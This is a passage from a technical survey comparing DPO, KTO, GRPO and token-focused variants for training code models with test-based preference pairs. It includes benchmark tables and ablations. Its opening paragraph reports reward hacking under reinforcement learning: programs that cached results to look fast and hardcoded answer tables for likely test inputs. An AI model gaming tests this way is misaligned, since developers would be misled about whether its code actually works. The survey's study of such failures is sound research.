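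Reinforcement learning had its own failures in this study. Some programs cached their results, which made them look very fast when the evaluation script ran them again. Others contained a table of answers for likely test inputs, such as the first 30 Fibonacci numbers. A fixed set of DPO pairs could also contain programs like these, but a developer can inspect it once before training. Under online reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to exploit new loopholes at any point during training.

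### DPO and GRPO with equal sampling

Reinforcement learning usually has the advantage of training on fresh samples throughout. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO did much better when developers collected new pairs from the updated model at each round. The rise from 0.0 to 3.2 percent with iterative DPO on CodeContests is consistent with those findings, although the result was still poor. A fair comparison of the objectives should give both methods the same supply of new programs.

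*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) ran such a comparison. For every method, the current policy generated eight programs per problem, these were scored on the same tests, and the model was updated once before sampling again. The paper's version of DPO used a broader rule than usual for forming pairs, in which one program is preferred to another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3 and C passes only test 1, then A is preferred to C, and B forms no pair with either. A group in which every program fails some test can still produce pairs, whereas GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward gets no training signal from it.

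The researchers also proposed a method of their own, POLPO. It gives each program a score equal to DPO's implicit reward, then maximizes the probability that all the observed comparisons hold together in a single ranking. With only one comparison, this is the same as DPO. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt, in percent, with GRPO using a pass-or-fail reward:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | DPO | GRPO | POLPO |
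|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MBPP | 30.0 | 39.7 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 62.4 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, APPS introductory | 20.5 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval | 70.1 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP subset | 68.5 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 74.9 |

In every row, DPO improved the model but trailed GRPO by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The gap on HumanEval is four problems. The two Qwen3 rows average three training runs, and on the 4B model the difference is well within the variation between runs. The other rows come from single runs. GRPO is probably a little better here, but no row shows anything like the collapse on CodeContests.

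POLPO matched or beat GRPO in all five rows. It uses DPO's implicit rewards as its scores, so DPO's weakness does not seem to come from defining rewards by the ratio between policy and reference model. Adding up a separate loss for each pair may matter more. Yamashita and colleagues designed POLPO and may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods, so another team would need to repeat the result.

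Which method does better also depends on the task, and GRPO doesn't always beat DPO when a program can check the output. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-4B to follow several instructions at once, with a program checking each one, the model followed all of them 61.0 percent of the time with DPO, compared with 57.1 percent with the better of two GRPO versions.

Reinforcement learning has a clearer lead when the goal is code that runs fast. *Afterburner* (2025) trained models to improve a program's efficiency over repeated attempts, using measurements from running it. After four iterations, GRPO scored highest, DPO second and SFT third. This fits Feng and colleagues' explanation for DPO's limited speed gains on Mercury: pairs sampled once can contain only the algorithms the starting model already writes, and the model's few correct programs for hard problems are often slow.

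DPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning only when it does not need new samples. Feng and colleagues generated about 377,000 programs for their DPO data. Their reinforcement-learning runs drew 64 programs per problem for 30 episodes, which would be about 7.2 million programs if an episode is one pass over the training problems. In the equal-sampling experiment, DPO had to generate and test as many programs as GRPO and still scored slightly lower, so there was little reason to prefer it for correctness.

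It is unclear how the gap changes with model size. In the Code Llama experiments, PPO's overall lead over iterative DPO on APPS was 4.4 points at 7B, 3.1 at 13B and 8.3 at 34B. GRPO's lead over DPO was 1.7 points on the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.3 on the larger one, though the larger model also had less room to improve. The largest model in the newer comparisons has 7 billion parameters, and the only results at 34 billion come from a model released in 2023.

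## Studies of how test results become preference pairs

These comparisons may disagree partly because the teams turned test results into pairs differently. Researchers usually sample several programs per problem, pair one that passed every test with one that failed, and skip problems where all the programs passed or all failed.

### What a pair leaves out

Suppose a model writes 20 programs for one problem and 3 of them pass. They form 190 possible pairs:

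- 51 pairs have one passing and one failing program.
- 3 pairs have two passing programs.
- 136 pairs have two failing programs.

When a model solves a problem in 3 of 20 attempts, DPO can use only the 51 pairs that combine a passing program with a failing one, and some teams keep just one of those pairs. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, sampled eight programs per problem and picked one such pair at random. Under that rule, a problem that the model solves 3 times out of 20 counts as much as one that it solves 17 times out of 20. GRPO takes the success rate into account. It would give each passing program an advantage of about 2.4 on the first problem and 0.4 on the second, so it reinforces passing programs more strongly when they are rare.

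Hard problems often yield no pair at all. The table gives the chance that every sampled program fails:

| Model's true pass rate | 8 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 82% |
| 5% | 66% | 36% |
| 15% | 27% | 4% |

By symmetry, these are also the chances that every program passes when the true pass rate is 99, 95 or 85 percent. Skipping problems that the model already solves does little harm, but it has the most to learn from the hardest problems.

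*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gets pairs from such problems by preferring the program that passes more tests or, if they tie, the one with fewer compile or runtime errors. This produces more pairs, but Li and colleagues' experiments with fractional rewards suggest that a program passing more tests is often no closer to being correct. Yamashita and colleagues' stricter rule, which also requires the winner to pass every test the loser passes, is somewhat safer.

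Miao and colleagues argue that DPO recovers finer distinctions by itself, since its implicit reward can differ between two failing programs. In one example, the task is to return 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list have an odd sum, and 1 otherwise. One program adds up the digits but always returns the opposite answer. The other checks whether the number itself is odd, and is right on some inputs by luck. The trained model's implicit reward is 1.05 higher for the first program. That seems reasonable, because the first program needs only a small repair, but the second would pass more tests. A difference in implicit reward therefore shows that the model distinguishes the two programs, but doesn't show that it ranks them correctly.

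### PLUM: pairs from a model's own programs

*PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) used collections of programming instructions that came without tests, so GPT-4 wrote tests and a reference solution for each instruction. The team kept the tests only if the solution passed them. About 64 percent were kept in OSS-Instruct, the main collection, and 42 percent in the harder Evol-Instruct. Each instruction ended up with three to five tests on average.

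The model being trained then wrote 20 programs per instruction. The team removed programs that did not run and instructions with no passing program. For DPO, it paired passing programs with failing ones at random.

The team also trained with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which labels single programs as good or bad and needs no pairs. Write r for a program's implicit reward and z for β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Leaving out the weights that balance the two classes, the losses are

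passing program: 1 − σ(r − z)

failing program: 1 − σ(z − r)

KTO can use all 20 programs in the example, including the 14 failures left over after each passing program has a partner. It also treats likelihood displacement differently from DPO. With β = 0.1 and z = 0, the two KTO losses add up to 0.83 if the rejected program's log-probability falls by 7 and the chosen program's stays the same. They add up to 0.94 if the rejected program's log-probability falls by 27 and the chosen program's falls by 20. The DPO loss is 0.403 in both cases.

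The table gives pass@1 scores, in percent, averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. Each average is recomputed from the individual scores.

| Model | Start | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
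| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 65.9 |

The paper prints an average of 77.4 for DPO on DeepSeek-Coder, which would put DPO ahead of KTO, but the four scores average 74.9.

DPO improved five of the six models and made little difference to OpenCodeInterpreter-CL. It also scored above rejection-sampling fine-tuning on every model, which suggests that the failing programs carried useful information. Some of these leads are tiny, such as three problems out of 164 for CodeQwen on HumanEval.

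KTO beat DPO on five of the six models. PLUM cites earlier reports that DPO becomes unstable as the chosen answers lose probability. However, the KTO runs also used more training programs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function.

How the rejected programs fail also affects the results. In one ablation, the team kept the same passing programs but rejected only programs that did not run. The results were usually worse than when the rejected programs ran and gave wrong answers, and sometimes worse than with no preference training. A model can learn to avoid code that crashes immediately without learning anything about the algorithm.

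The team also tried an online version of DPO, which samples new programs from the updated model, on a set of LeetCode problems. CodeQwen rose from 33.9 percent to 36.7 with ordinary DPO and 37.2 with online DPO. Magicoder-DS rose from 19.4 percent to 22.2 and 23.3 respectively. If the test set has 180 problems, which fits these percentages, online DPO solved one more problem than ordinary DPO with CodeQwen and two more with Magicoder-DS. These gains are too small to show that resampling helped.

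### CodeDPO: ranking programs and tests together

If a model writes the tests, some will be wrong, and a correct program can fail a wrong test. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores programs and tests together. A program's score rises when it passes high-scoring tests, and a test's score rises when high-scoring programs pass it.

Every program and test starts with a score of 1. In the paper's small example, each new test score is half the old one plus half the sum of the scores of the programs that pass it. The program scores then change by the same rule, using the new test scores.

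| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | fail | 1.75 | 2.69 |
| Program 2 | pass | fail | fail | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Program 3 | fail | fail | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In round 1, two programs pass test 1, so its score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.5. Tests 2 and 3 stay at 1. Program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, so it gets 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.75.

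No program passes all three tests, so the usual rule would yield no chosen program. Counting passed tests would put program 1 first but leave programs 2 and 3 tied. Mutual ranking puts program 2 ahead of program 3 because another program also passes the test that program 2 passes. This is sensible if errors occur at random, but programs and tests from the same model can reflect the same misunderstanding of the problem. If program 3 were the only correct one, the method would give it the lowest score.

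For the real dataset, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote 15 programs and 15 tests per problem. This produced 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed. The team trained smaller models on these pairs, adding a weighted SFT term on the chosen programs to the DPO loss. To measure the effect of labelling, it also built pairs by other rules and trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on each set:

| How the pairs were ranked | Rank correlation with true accuracy | HumanEval after training | MBPP after training |
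|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 31.5 | 57.4 |
| At random | | 21.3 | 48.9 |
| Passing all tests or not | 0.61 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Number of tests passed | 0.77 | 37.2 | 58.4 |
| Mutual ranking | 0.86 | 42.1 | 61.4 |

The order is the same in all three columns, and random pairs made the model much worse. This comparison is some of the best evidence that label quality matters, because the model and the training method stayed the same. It probably overstates the advantage over *PLUM*, though, because *CodeDPO* treats the pass-all rule as similar to *PLUM*'s, but *PLUM* used tests generated by GPT-4 and removed those that the reference solution failed.

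SFT on the chosen programs alone raised the same model's HumanEval score to 39.0 percent, a gain of about 7.5 points, compared with 10.5 for the full method. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, SFT accounted for 8.5 of the 12.2 points gained. The rejected programs added the remaining 3 or 4 points in each case.

KTO performed worse than DPO on all three models in this study. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, it scored 54.9 percent on HumanEval, compared with 59.8 percent for DPO. Across this study and *PLUM*, neither loss is consistently better.

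### DSTC: making the test part of the answer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, had StarCoder2-15B-Instruct write both the programs and the tests, with no help from a stronger model. Their method chooses a test to go with each program:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. Its test is the hardest one it passes, measured by how few programs pass.
3. The rejected test is the one that the most programs pass, as long as at least one program fails it.
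4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail the rejected test.

In the matrix above, the chosen answer is program 1 with test 2, and the rejected answer is program 3 with test 1. Each answer consists of the program, a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the following assertions, and the test. The label is exact even if a test is wrong, because program 1 passes test 2 and program 3 fails test 1. But the label now describes whether a program and a test agree, so a model can improve by writing better tests as well as better programs.

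To check the pairs, the team ran both programs against tests written by the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2. With a simpler selection, 45.1 percent of the chosen programs and 23.1 percent of the rejected ones passed. In 26.2 percent of pairs the chosen program passed and the rejected one failed. These three figures determine the rest of the table:

| Pairs in which | Simpler selection | DSTC |
|---|---|---|
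| only the chosen program passes | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| only the rejected program passes | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| both pass | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| both fail | 50.7% | 46.4% |

Few pairs rank a wrong program above a correct one. The larger problem is that most pairs compare two correct programs or two wrong ones, yet DPO treats every label as certain. Even with DSTC's selection, 61 percent of pairs are of this kind.

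Better pairs did improve the results. HumanEval scores for StarCoder2 moved as follows:

| Training | Simpler pairs | DSTC pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| DPO | 70.1 | 74.4 |
| KTO | 62.8 | 73.8 |

With the simpler pairs, DPO solved three fewer problems and KTO solved fifteen fewer, so preference training that relies on a model's own tests can do harm. But DPO on the same pairs raised the MBPP score from 75.2 to 76.9, so the harm was not general.

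DSTC concludes that both parts of its method, the selection rule and joining the test to the program, are necessary, but its ablation supports this only for the selection rule. DPO scored lower on seven of eight benchmark settings without the rule, but when the test was not joined to the program, it scored lower on four and higher on three.

### Wrong tests and tests that stop finding errors

*ACES* (2026) runs a single generated test on a correct program and a wrong one, and records which program the test favours. On HumanEval, the test favoured the correct program in 22.6 percent of cases, the wrong one in 5.3 percent and neither in 72.2 percent. On MBPP, the figures were 30.7, 10.2 and 59.1 percent. When a test separated the two programs, it favoured the wrong one 19 percent of the time on HumanEval and 25 percent on MBPP. Labels from a single generated test would therefore be very noisy,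 which is why pooling many tests helps.

Random labeling errors mildly change DPO's target by making the best margin finite. If similar pairs carry the wrong label 10 percent of the time, the best margin is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. This holds only if the model cannot memorize each pair. CodeDPO trained its models for up to ten passes over the data, which may explain why random pairs harmed them instead of leaving them near the reference model.

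Adding errors on purpose would give a cleaner measurement. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning by flipping unit-test results at a chosen rate during training, then evaluating the model with the original tests. It also varies whether the errors are independent or affect all of a program's tests together. The same design would suit DPO, where noise may do more harm because a mislabelled pair is repeated in every pass over the data.

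With a suite of weak tests, the usual rule labels wrong programs as chosen. As the model improves, more problems also appear fully solved and stop yielding pairs. In *CodeDPO*, however, a test that every program passes, such as `assert True`, adds the same amount to every score and does not change the ranking.

According to *ACE* (2026), once a model is moderately strong, generated tests increasingly confirm correct behaviour instead of exposing the remaining errors. *ACE* therefore trains one model as both programmer and test writer, and has it write 16 programs and 16 test inputs per problem. KTO trains the model to write inputs that make programs crash or run forever, and SFT trains it on the programs that handle those inputs without failing. The paper reports that after five rounds on about 4,500 CodeContests problems, pass@1 scores were 3 to 7 points above those of methods that train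 a programmer with an ordinary test writer.

The method needs no expected outputs, so it avoids tests whose expected outputs are wrong. But it cannot detect a program that runs without error and returns the wrong result. *ACE* applies preference training only to the test writer, so it is evidence about where useful tests can come from, not about DPO as a way to train the programmer.

### Keeping ties

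Two passing programs for the same problem are tied on correctness, as are two failing ones. Chen and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on ties supplied the formula for DPO's ideal policy, replace the Bradley–Terry model with models that allow a third outcome. In the version by Rao and Kupper, with m for the margin,

P(chosen wins) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α)

The constant α sets how large a difference must be before a judge notices it. The researchers chose α = log 3, which makes two equally good answers tie half the time. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is lowest when m = 0, so training keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities at its value in the reference model. They also tested Davidson's model of ties, which behaves similarly.

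In translation and summarization experiments, the new losses could use tied pairs without the drop in quality seen with ordinary DPO, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model than with DPO on clear pairs alone. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs strongly preferred one response over the other in pairs that were really ties. A code model might likewise strongly favour one correct program over another for no good reason.

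In the opening example, this approach could use the 139 pairs that DPO discards. For two passing programs, penalized reinforcement learning also has m = 0 as its target. But the tie loss, like DPO's, depends only on the margin, so it does not prevent displacement. On a problem where every sample fails, training on ties would preserve the proportions among the failures and would not move the model toward a solution. None of the studies covered here tested these losses on code.

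### Why some studies find gains and others find losses

Most of the teams in this section improved their models, but DPO after SFT lowered scores on APPS and CodeContests. Studies have tested the source of the programs more directly than any other factor. Miao and colleagues built DPO pairs from CodeQwen1.5 and from DeepSeek-Coder, then trained each model on the other's pairs. The PLUM team repeated its KTO training with programs from four other models. The table averages the same four benchmark scores as before. The DPO rows show Miao and colleagues' results, and the KTO rows show *PLUM*'s.

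| Loss and model | Start | Own programs | Another model's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, CodeQwen1.5 | 76.3 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| DPO, DeepSeek-Coder | 71.7 | 74.0 | 71.1 |
| KTO, CodeQwen1.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 77.3 to 79.0 |
| KTO, DeepSeek-Coder | 71.8 | 76.2 | 74.0 to 76.0 |
| KTO, Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 70.9 | 67.0 to 68.6 |
| KTO, Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 76.0 | 73.8 to 75.8 |

On-policy programs did better in every comparison, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Programs from stronger models did not make better pairs. For DeepSeek-Coder, programs from a 1.3B model led to a score of 76.0, compared with 74.0 for programs from a 33B model.

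On-policy training may help more on hard problems. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with KTO on programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B instead of its own, using the same problems and tests. Its score was lower than with on-policy training on LiveCodeBench (11.2 percent, down from 12.7) and on the hard part of BigCodeBench (11.5 percent, down from 12.2), but slightly higher on HumanEval. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also found on-policy DPO 7 points better for coding, although it compared answers with an automated judge instead of a test suite. For creative writing, off-policy pairs were better by about 3 points.

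These effects are real but too small to explain a fall to zero on CodeContests. Off-policy pairs can also work well. All of *CodeDPO*'s programs came from a different model, and *ExCoT* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, reports gains from DPO on GPT-4o's answers, before any on-policy rounds.

It may matter more whether the two programs in a pair have the same author. In *CodeDPO* and in the swaps above, one model wrote both, so the programs differ mainly in whether they work. Xu and colleagues often paired a human solution with a model's failure, and Yin and colleagues mixed programs from people and several models. *PLUM* came closest to testing this directly in another experiment. It kept the model's own passing programs but made the rejected ones by automatically inserting bugs, such as off-by-one loops, swapped arguments and negated conditions. All four models ended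 below their starting scores. Magicoder-DS fell from 66.1 to 61.2, whereas it reached 70.9 when the rejected programs were its own failures.

That result has at least two other explanations. The mutated programs were nearly identical to the passing ones, as in the `range(n)` example, so training both raised and lowered the probability of almost every token. The script also checked only the mutated programs' syntax, so some of them may still have been correct. In any case, making negative examples by planting small bugs in correct code looks like a bad idea.

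The choice of SFT baseline explains part of the disagreement about which method is better. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a weak baseline. It lowered the average score for four of *PLUM*'s six models and for all three of Miao and colleagues' models, although their paper describes it as an improvement. SFT on programs written by people or stronger models did better in Yin and colleagues' study and produced most of *CodeDPO*'s gain. However, a weak baseline doesn't explain every result. When *PLUM* started from three base models, KTO averaged 0.9 to 2.0 points higher than SFT on the solutions supplied with the instructions. The choice of baseline also can't explain why further DPO training made an SFT model worse.

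Easier benchmarks probably matter less than they seem to, because *PLUM* and *CodeDPO* also report gains on LiveCodeBench. *CodeDPO* raised Magicoder-S-DS from 10.7 to 16.3 percent on medium problems there, though the model still solved under 1 percent of hard ones. The difficulty of the training problems has a clearer effect. When *PLUM* applied its own procedure to CodeContests, DPO moved Magicoder-S-DS only from 71.9 to 72.0, compared with 73.4 after training on OSS-Instruct. Yet Miao and colleagues trained on problems from LeetCode and the contest site Codeforces, and all three of their models improved. One was a Code Llama model, which rose from 43.0 to 45.3, so the Code Llama family is not the cause of the earlier failures either.

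Test quality has a large effect within *CodeDPO* and *DSTC*, but it does not explain the conflict, because DPO did poorly with some of the seemingly better tests. *PLUM* got gains from three to five GPT-4 tests per problem but almost nothing from CodeContests, which has human-written tests that the AlphaCode team strengthened. Yin and colleagues chose the APPS test set because it had more tests, and DPO still did poorly.

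A simpler difference, the number of attempts each study scored, has received less attention. Miao and colleagues, *CodeDPO* and *DSTC* all measured one attempt per problem, using the model's most likely token at each step, and *PLUM* also reports pass@1. The two studies that found losses on APPS measured pass@5, which squeezing can lower while pass@1 rises. The same training might therefore count as a gain in one study and a loss in another. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30 percent of the time, so its average pass@1 is 30 percent and its average pass@5 is 83 percent. If training raises one pass rate to 90 percent and lowers the other to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45 percent and average pass@5 falls to 50 percent.

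This cannot explain why the CodeContests model wrote meaningless code, but it could explain many of the smaller losses. A team with saved models could check this without new training by drawing 20 programs per problem before and after DPO and computing both scores from the same samples.

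## Trials of losses aimed at the faulty part of a program

A test passes or fails a program as a whole, even when only one condition in it is wrong. The following program should count the scores that reach a cutoff:

```python
def count_passes(scores, cutoff):
    count = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s > cutoff:
            count += 1
    return count
```

For the scores 50, 60 and 70 and a cutoff of 60, the faulty program returns 1 instead of 2, because the condition should be `s >= cutoff`. Suppose a DPO pair matches this program with a correct version that differs only in the comparison sign. As with the `range(n)` bug, DPO then lowers the probability of every token in the faulty program from the sign onward, including the correct lines `count += 1` and `return count`.

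Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term credit assignment for working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure. Several teams have tried to do this within a program by changing which tokens count in the loss. For the pair above, treating each comparison sign as one token, the methods would train on these parts:

| Method | Raised in the correct program | Lowered in the faulty program |
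|---|---|---|
| DPO | `>=` and everything after it | `>` and everything after it |
| Focused-DPO | `>=` (counted twice) and everything after it | `>` (counted twice) |
| Target-DPO | the whole program | `if s > cutoff:` |
| Fill-in-the-middle, on the `if` block | `>=` to the end of `count += 1` | `>` to the end of `count += 1` |
| Function-level tests | the whole program | the whole program, since it has only one function |

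Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the last two lines by 5 in both programs. DPO's margin stays the same. Focused-DPO and Target-DPO count those lines only in the correct program, so with β = 0.1 their margins fall by 0.5. Their losses therefore discourage the kind of displacement that near-identical pairs can cause.

### Focused-DPO

*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) locates errors by comparing a model's own programs. The model writes ten programs per problem, along with tests, and the mutual ranking from *CodeDPO* selects the best program. The method then uses the tests that this program passes to decide which of the others are correct. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect program, it removes the shared opening and ending and treats what remains as the error-prone point. It favours pairs with a large gap in ranking score and a long shared opening and ending.

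Write Δ for the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a stretch of code, given everything before it. The margin becomes

m = β · [2Δ(correct middle) + Δ(ending of the correct program) − 2Δ(faulty middle)]

The middle is usually much longer than a comparison sign. In the 5,000 training pairs for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, it averaged 57 tokens in the chosen programs and 43 in the rejected ones, roughly a third of each program.

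To check that the middle matters, the team had the model continue from the shared opening plus one of the two middles. Its programs passed 90.0 percent of the time from the correct middle and 3.2 percent from the faulty one. Because the team had selected pairs in which the middle separates a passing program from a failing one, this contrast confirms that such pairs exist but gives little information about how common they are among a model's failures.

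The table compares training methods on the same dataset, using pass@1 averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions:

| Model | Start | SFT | DPO | Focused-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 82.5 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 72.1 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 71.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 77.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
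| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 53.5 | 53.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 |

Ordinary DPO improved every model a little, and Focused-DPO beat it by 1.4 to 3.7 points, or 2.3 on average. Both used the same data, so this lead comes from the loss. Finding the error doesn't account for all of it, because TDPO, a variant that constrains the KL divergence at each token without locating mistakes, beat DPO by about half as much.

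Zhang and colleagues also changed one part of the loss at a time on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct:

| Version | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Focused-DPO | 87.8 | 76.2 |
| Middle counted once | 87.2 | 74.9 |
| Middle counted five times | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Ending of the faulty program included | 86.6 | 74.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 74.3 |
| Before training | 84.1 | 71.4 |

With the faulty program's ending left out, the model solved two more problems on HumanEval+ and five more on MBPP+. The theory predicts a gain, but one this small could be chance. Too much emphasis on the middle did far more damage, lowering the model's scores well below where they started.

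### Target-DPO and its record of repairs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, use the edit that fixed an error to locate it. They call the method Target-DPO. The details and scores given here come from an earlier version of the paper, *IterPref*, in which they called the method IterPref.

The CodeFlow dataset records successive repairs. GPT-4o wrote a task, a program and a test file, then revised the program after each failure. The pass rate was 36.7 percent for the first version and 67.5 percent after five rounds of repair. The dataset excludes programs that worked immediately and programs that never worked. For the rest, the final version became the chosen program and a random earlier version the rejected one.

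An algorithm finds the longest sequence of lines that both versions contain in the same order and marks all other lines as changed. In the example, the only marked line in the faulty program is `if s > cutoff:`. Filters removed pairs with more than 20 marked lines in the rejected program, and GPT-4o removed pairs that differed only in things like formatting or variable names, leaving 59,302 pairs.

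The margin is then

m = β · [Δ(whole correct program) − Δ(changed lines of the faulty program)]

The shared lines of the correct program no longer cancel, so the loss raises their probability much as SFT would. This makes SFT on the chosen programs an important comparison. For the base models, the team used RPO, which is DPO with an SFT term added. The scores are averages over the same four benchmarks as before:

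| Model and type of loss | Start | SFT | Ordinary loss | With Target-DPO's mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, DPO | 77.7 | 80.8 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, RPO | 63.6 | 80.4 | 63.1 | 81.8 |

On the same pairs, ordinary DPO made CodeQwen worse, and RPO left Qwen2.5-Coder about where it started despite its SFT term. Masking the shared lines of the rejected program reversed both results. The pairs are therefore usable, and the harm came from applying an ordinary preference loss to nearly identical programs.

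SFT came within about 1.4 points of Target-DPO on both models. Most of the improvement over the starting model came from training on good programs, and focusing on the faulty lines added a little more. For Qwen2.5-Coder, Wu and colleagues report a starting HumanEval score of 61.6 percent, while the Focused-DPO paper reports 83.5 percent, so prompting or answer format probably lowered the starting score in Wu and colleagues' test. Some of that model's improvement may therefore be unrelated to coding errors.

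The learning rate is another possible confound. Wu and colleagues trained their 7B models at 10⁻⁵, ten times the original DPO default. If the ordinary runs used the same rate, it may explain part of their poor results.

Two ablations suggest that the mask has to leave only the changed lines of the faulty program. Using ordinary DPO on half of each batch reduced CodeQwen's average from 82.2 to 77.6. Adding one or two lines of context on each side of the changed lines reduced it to 76.4, which is below the starting score. In another trial, masking the shared lines in the correct program as well, so that only the changed lines remained on both sides, caused the model to lose its basic ability to write code.

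Target-DPO did not do as well when *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* reran it on three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 6.7 billion parameters. The models' average scores across seven benchmark results changed by +0.1, +0.4 and −0.3 points, each slightly below the change from ordinary DPO. The DPO runs used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The results do suggest that Target-DPO's large gains elsewhere depend on the starting model and the training setup.

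### Blocks from a syntax tree

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, choose where an error can occur before the model writes anything. They parse a correct solution from the APPS training set into an abstract syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program nest, such as an `if` block inside a `for` block inside a function.

The method removes one such block and asks the model to write it again, given the code before and after. Many code models can already do this because their training included a fill-in-the-middle task meant for code completion. The model writes five versions of the block, and the original tests run on the program with each version inserted. A passing and a failing version form a pair, and the loss uses only the tokens in the block. One solution can therefore yield several pairs without any new tests.

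For the `if` block, the loss excludes `return count` but still includes `count += 1`. It pushes the probability of `count += 1` up after the correct condition and down after the faulty one, so the method limits conflicting updates to fewer tokens but does not eliminate them.

Across Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the full method beat ordinary DPO by 1.5 to 1.6 points. These averages cover eight scores, including APPS, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calls to many library functions. Ren and colleagues also tested variants on the 1.5B model, and the same average separates the contributions:

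| Training | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.2 |
| Blocks in random order instead of shortest first | 43.1 |
| Loss also covers the code after the block | 42.8 |
| Loss covers the entire program | 42.6 |
| Code after the block removed throughout | 42.1 |
| Random snippets instead of syntax-tree blocks | 41.6 |
| Ordinary DPO on whole programs | 41.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, with extra epochs to match the number of examples | 36.9 |
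| Before training | 38.7 |

Applying the loss to the entire program is equivalent to ordinary DPO on the new pairs, and it scored 42.6. The new data therefore account for 0.9 of the 1.5 points gained over DPO on whole programs, and the narrower loss accounts for the other 0.6. That 0.6 is uncertain. Including the code before the block in the loss should not change the score, since those terms cancel, but the scores with and without it differ by 0.2, so differences of that size are evidently noise.

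The narrower loss had its clearest effect on LiveCodeBench, where the full method scored 10.8 percent and the two versions with a wider loss scored 8.2 and 8.1. The ablation may understate the harm from the ending because about half of the training examples used the fill-in format. That format places the later code before the missing block, so the ending's terms cancel as well in those examples.

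These results don't fit well with the collapse that Wu and colleagues saw when they masked both programs. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model must learn from complete correct programs, yet Ren and colleagues got gains by training on matching fragments. Ren's fragments were complete blocks that the model had written itself, and Ren's learning rate was 10⁻⁶, one tenth of Wu's. Either difference could explain the conflict.

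Ren and colleagues also ran Focused-DPO. It scored 0.3 points below ordinary DPO on the 1.5B model and 0.7 and 0.5 points above it on the larger ones. They attribute the lower score to the 1.5B model's programs, whose shared openings and endings were shorter. Focused-DPO was again trained on its own pairs, so the two methods differed in more than the loss.

### Tests for individual functions

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* uses tests, rather than a comparison of two texts, to find the faulty part. Its method, STEP-KTODER, needs programs with several functions. The example could take this form:

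```python
def reaches(s, cutoff):
    return s > cutoff

def count_passes(scores, cutoff):
    return sum(reaches(s, cutoff) for s in scores)
```

A test that `reaches(60, 60)` returns true would mark the first function as faulty. The second function passes its own tests, because the method inserts each function into a correct program before testing it.

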